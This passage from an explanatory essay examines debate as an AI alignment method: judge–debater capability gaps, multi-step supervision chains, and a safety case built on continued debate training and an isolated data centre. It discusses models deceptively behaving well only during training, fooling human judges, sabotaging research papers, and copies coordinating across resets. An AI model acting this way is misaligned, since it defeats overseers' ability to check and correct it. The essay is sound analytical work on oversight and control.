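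### Small gaps between models

Most experiments with model judges have used even more similar pairs. For example, the Qwen models in the programming experiments were close in ability and probably approached problems in similar ways. A person supervising a far stronger system might face arguments that use concepts no person has worked out.

The comparison could also be too pessimistic. Related models may have the same blind spots, while a person might notice an error that both would miss. An experiment with two similar models can't show which of these differences matters more.

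One reply is that people won't have to judge the strongest systems directly. They could supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, which would judge the next model, and so on. The Google DeepMind researchers expect developers to work this way. The gap in ability between judge and model would stay small at each step, and experiments with similarly capable models would be a fair test of that step.

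Every step has to succeed, though. If each of three steps works 90 percent of the time, all three work only 73 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues make the same assumption, but they acknowledge that errors could build up from one step to the next. If the first model learned to fool its human judges, it might reward the same tricks in its successor. Researchers could test this on problems with known answers by training several generations of models, each judged by the one before, and checking whether the last one still gives correct answers.

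In the 2018 argument, the judge can be vastly weaker than the debaters as long as the last step is simple enough to check, just as a novice can score a game between two Go programs. So in theory, debate depends on whether a difficult question can be broken into steps that simple, and not only on the size of the gap between judge and debaters. Two or three rounds of free argument about a story or a program barely test whether this can be done, whichever models take part.

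### Keeping the model accurate in use

A model that gives correct answers at the end of training may later stop doing so, either because it faces new kinds of questions or because it behaved well only to get through training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training it by debate while the company uses it. Each answer and action would go through a debate, and the company would retrain the model at regular intervals. A separately trained version of the model would debate each finished research paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. The experiments on stories and mathematics did not test anything like this, because they measured accuracy on fixed sets of problems.

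Even then, the model would make some mistakes. The last part of the argument is that they would be too few to cause serious harm. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions per run, 1 percent of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes 50 bad actions. The model would average 10 bad actions per run, well short of 50.

But a 1 percent average over 100 runs would also allow one run in which every action was bad. Regular retraining is supposed to prevent mistakes from accumulating in this way, but it can correct only those that the debates expose. Because of this, Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as possible, and they warn that copies of the model might coordinate across runs despite the resets. Their calculation therefore depends as much on the isolated data centre as on debate.

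*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more generally. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system at deployment. Continued debate training would extend supervision beyond deployment, but it wouldn't identify hazards that nobody had thought to debate.

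The argument also fails wherever a single bad action could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think it is more realistic to use debate earlier, with a less capable system that works under tight restrictions and helps with the research needed to make its successors safe.
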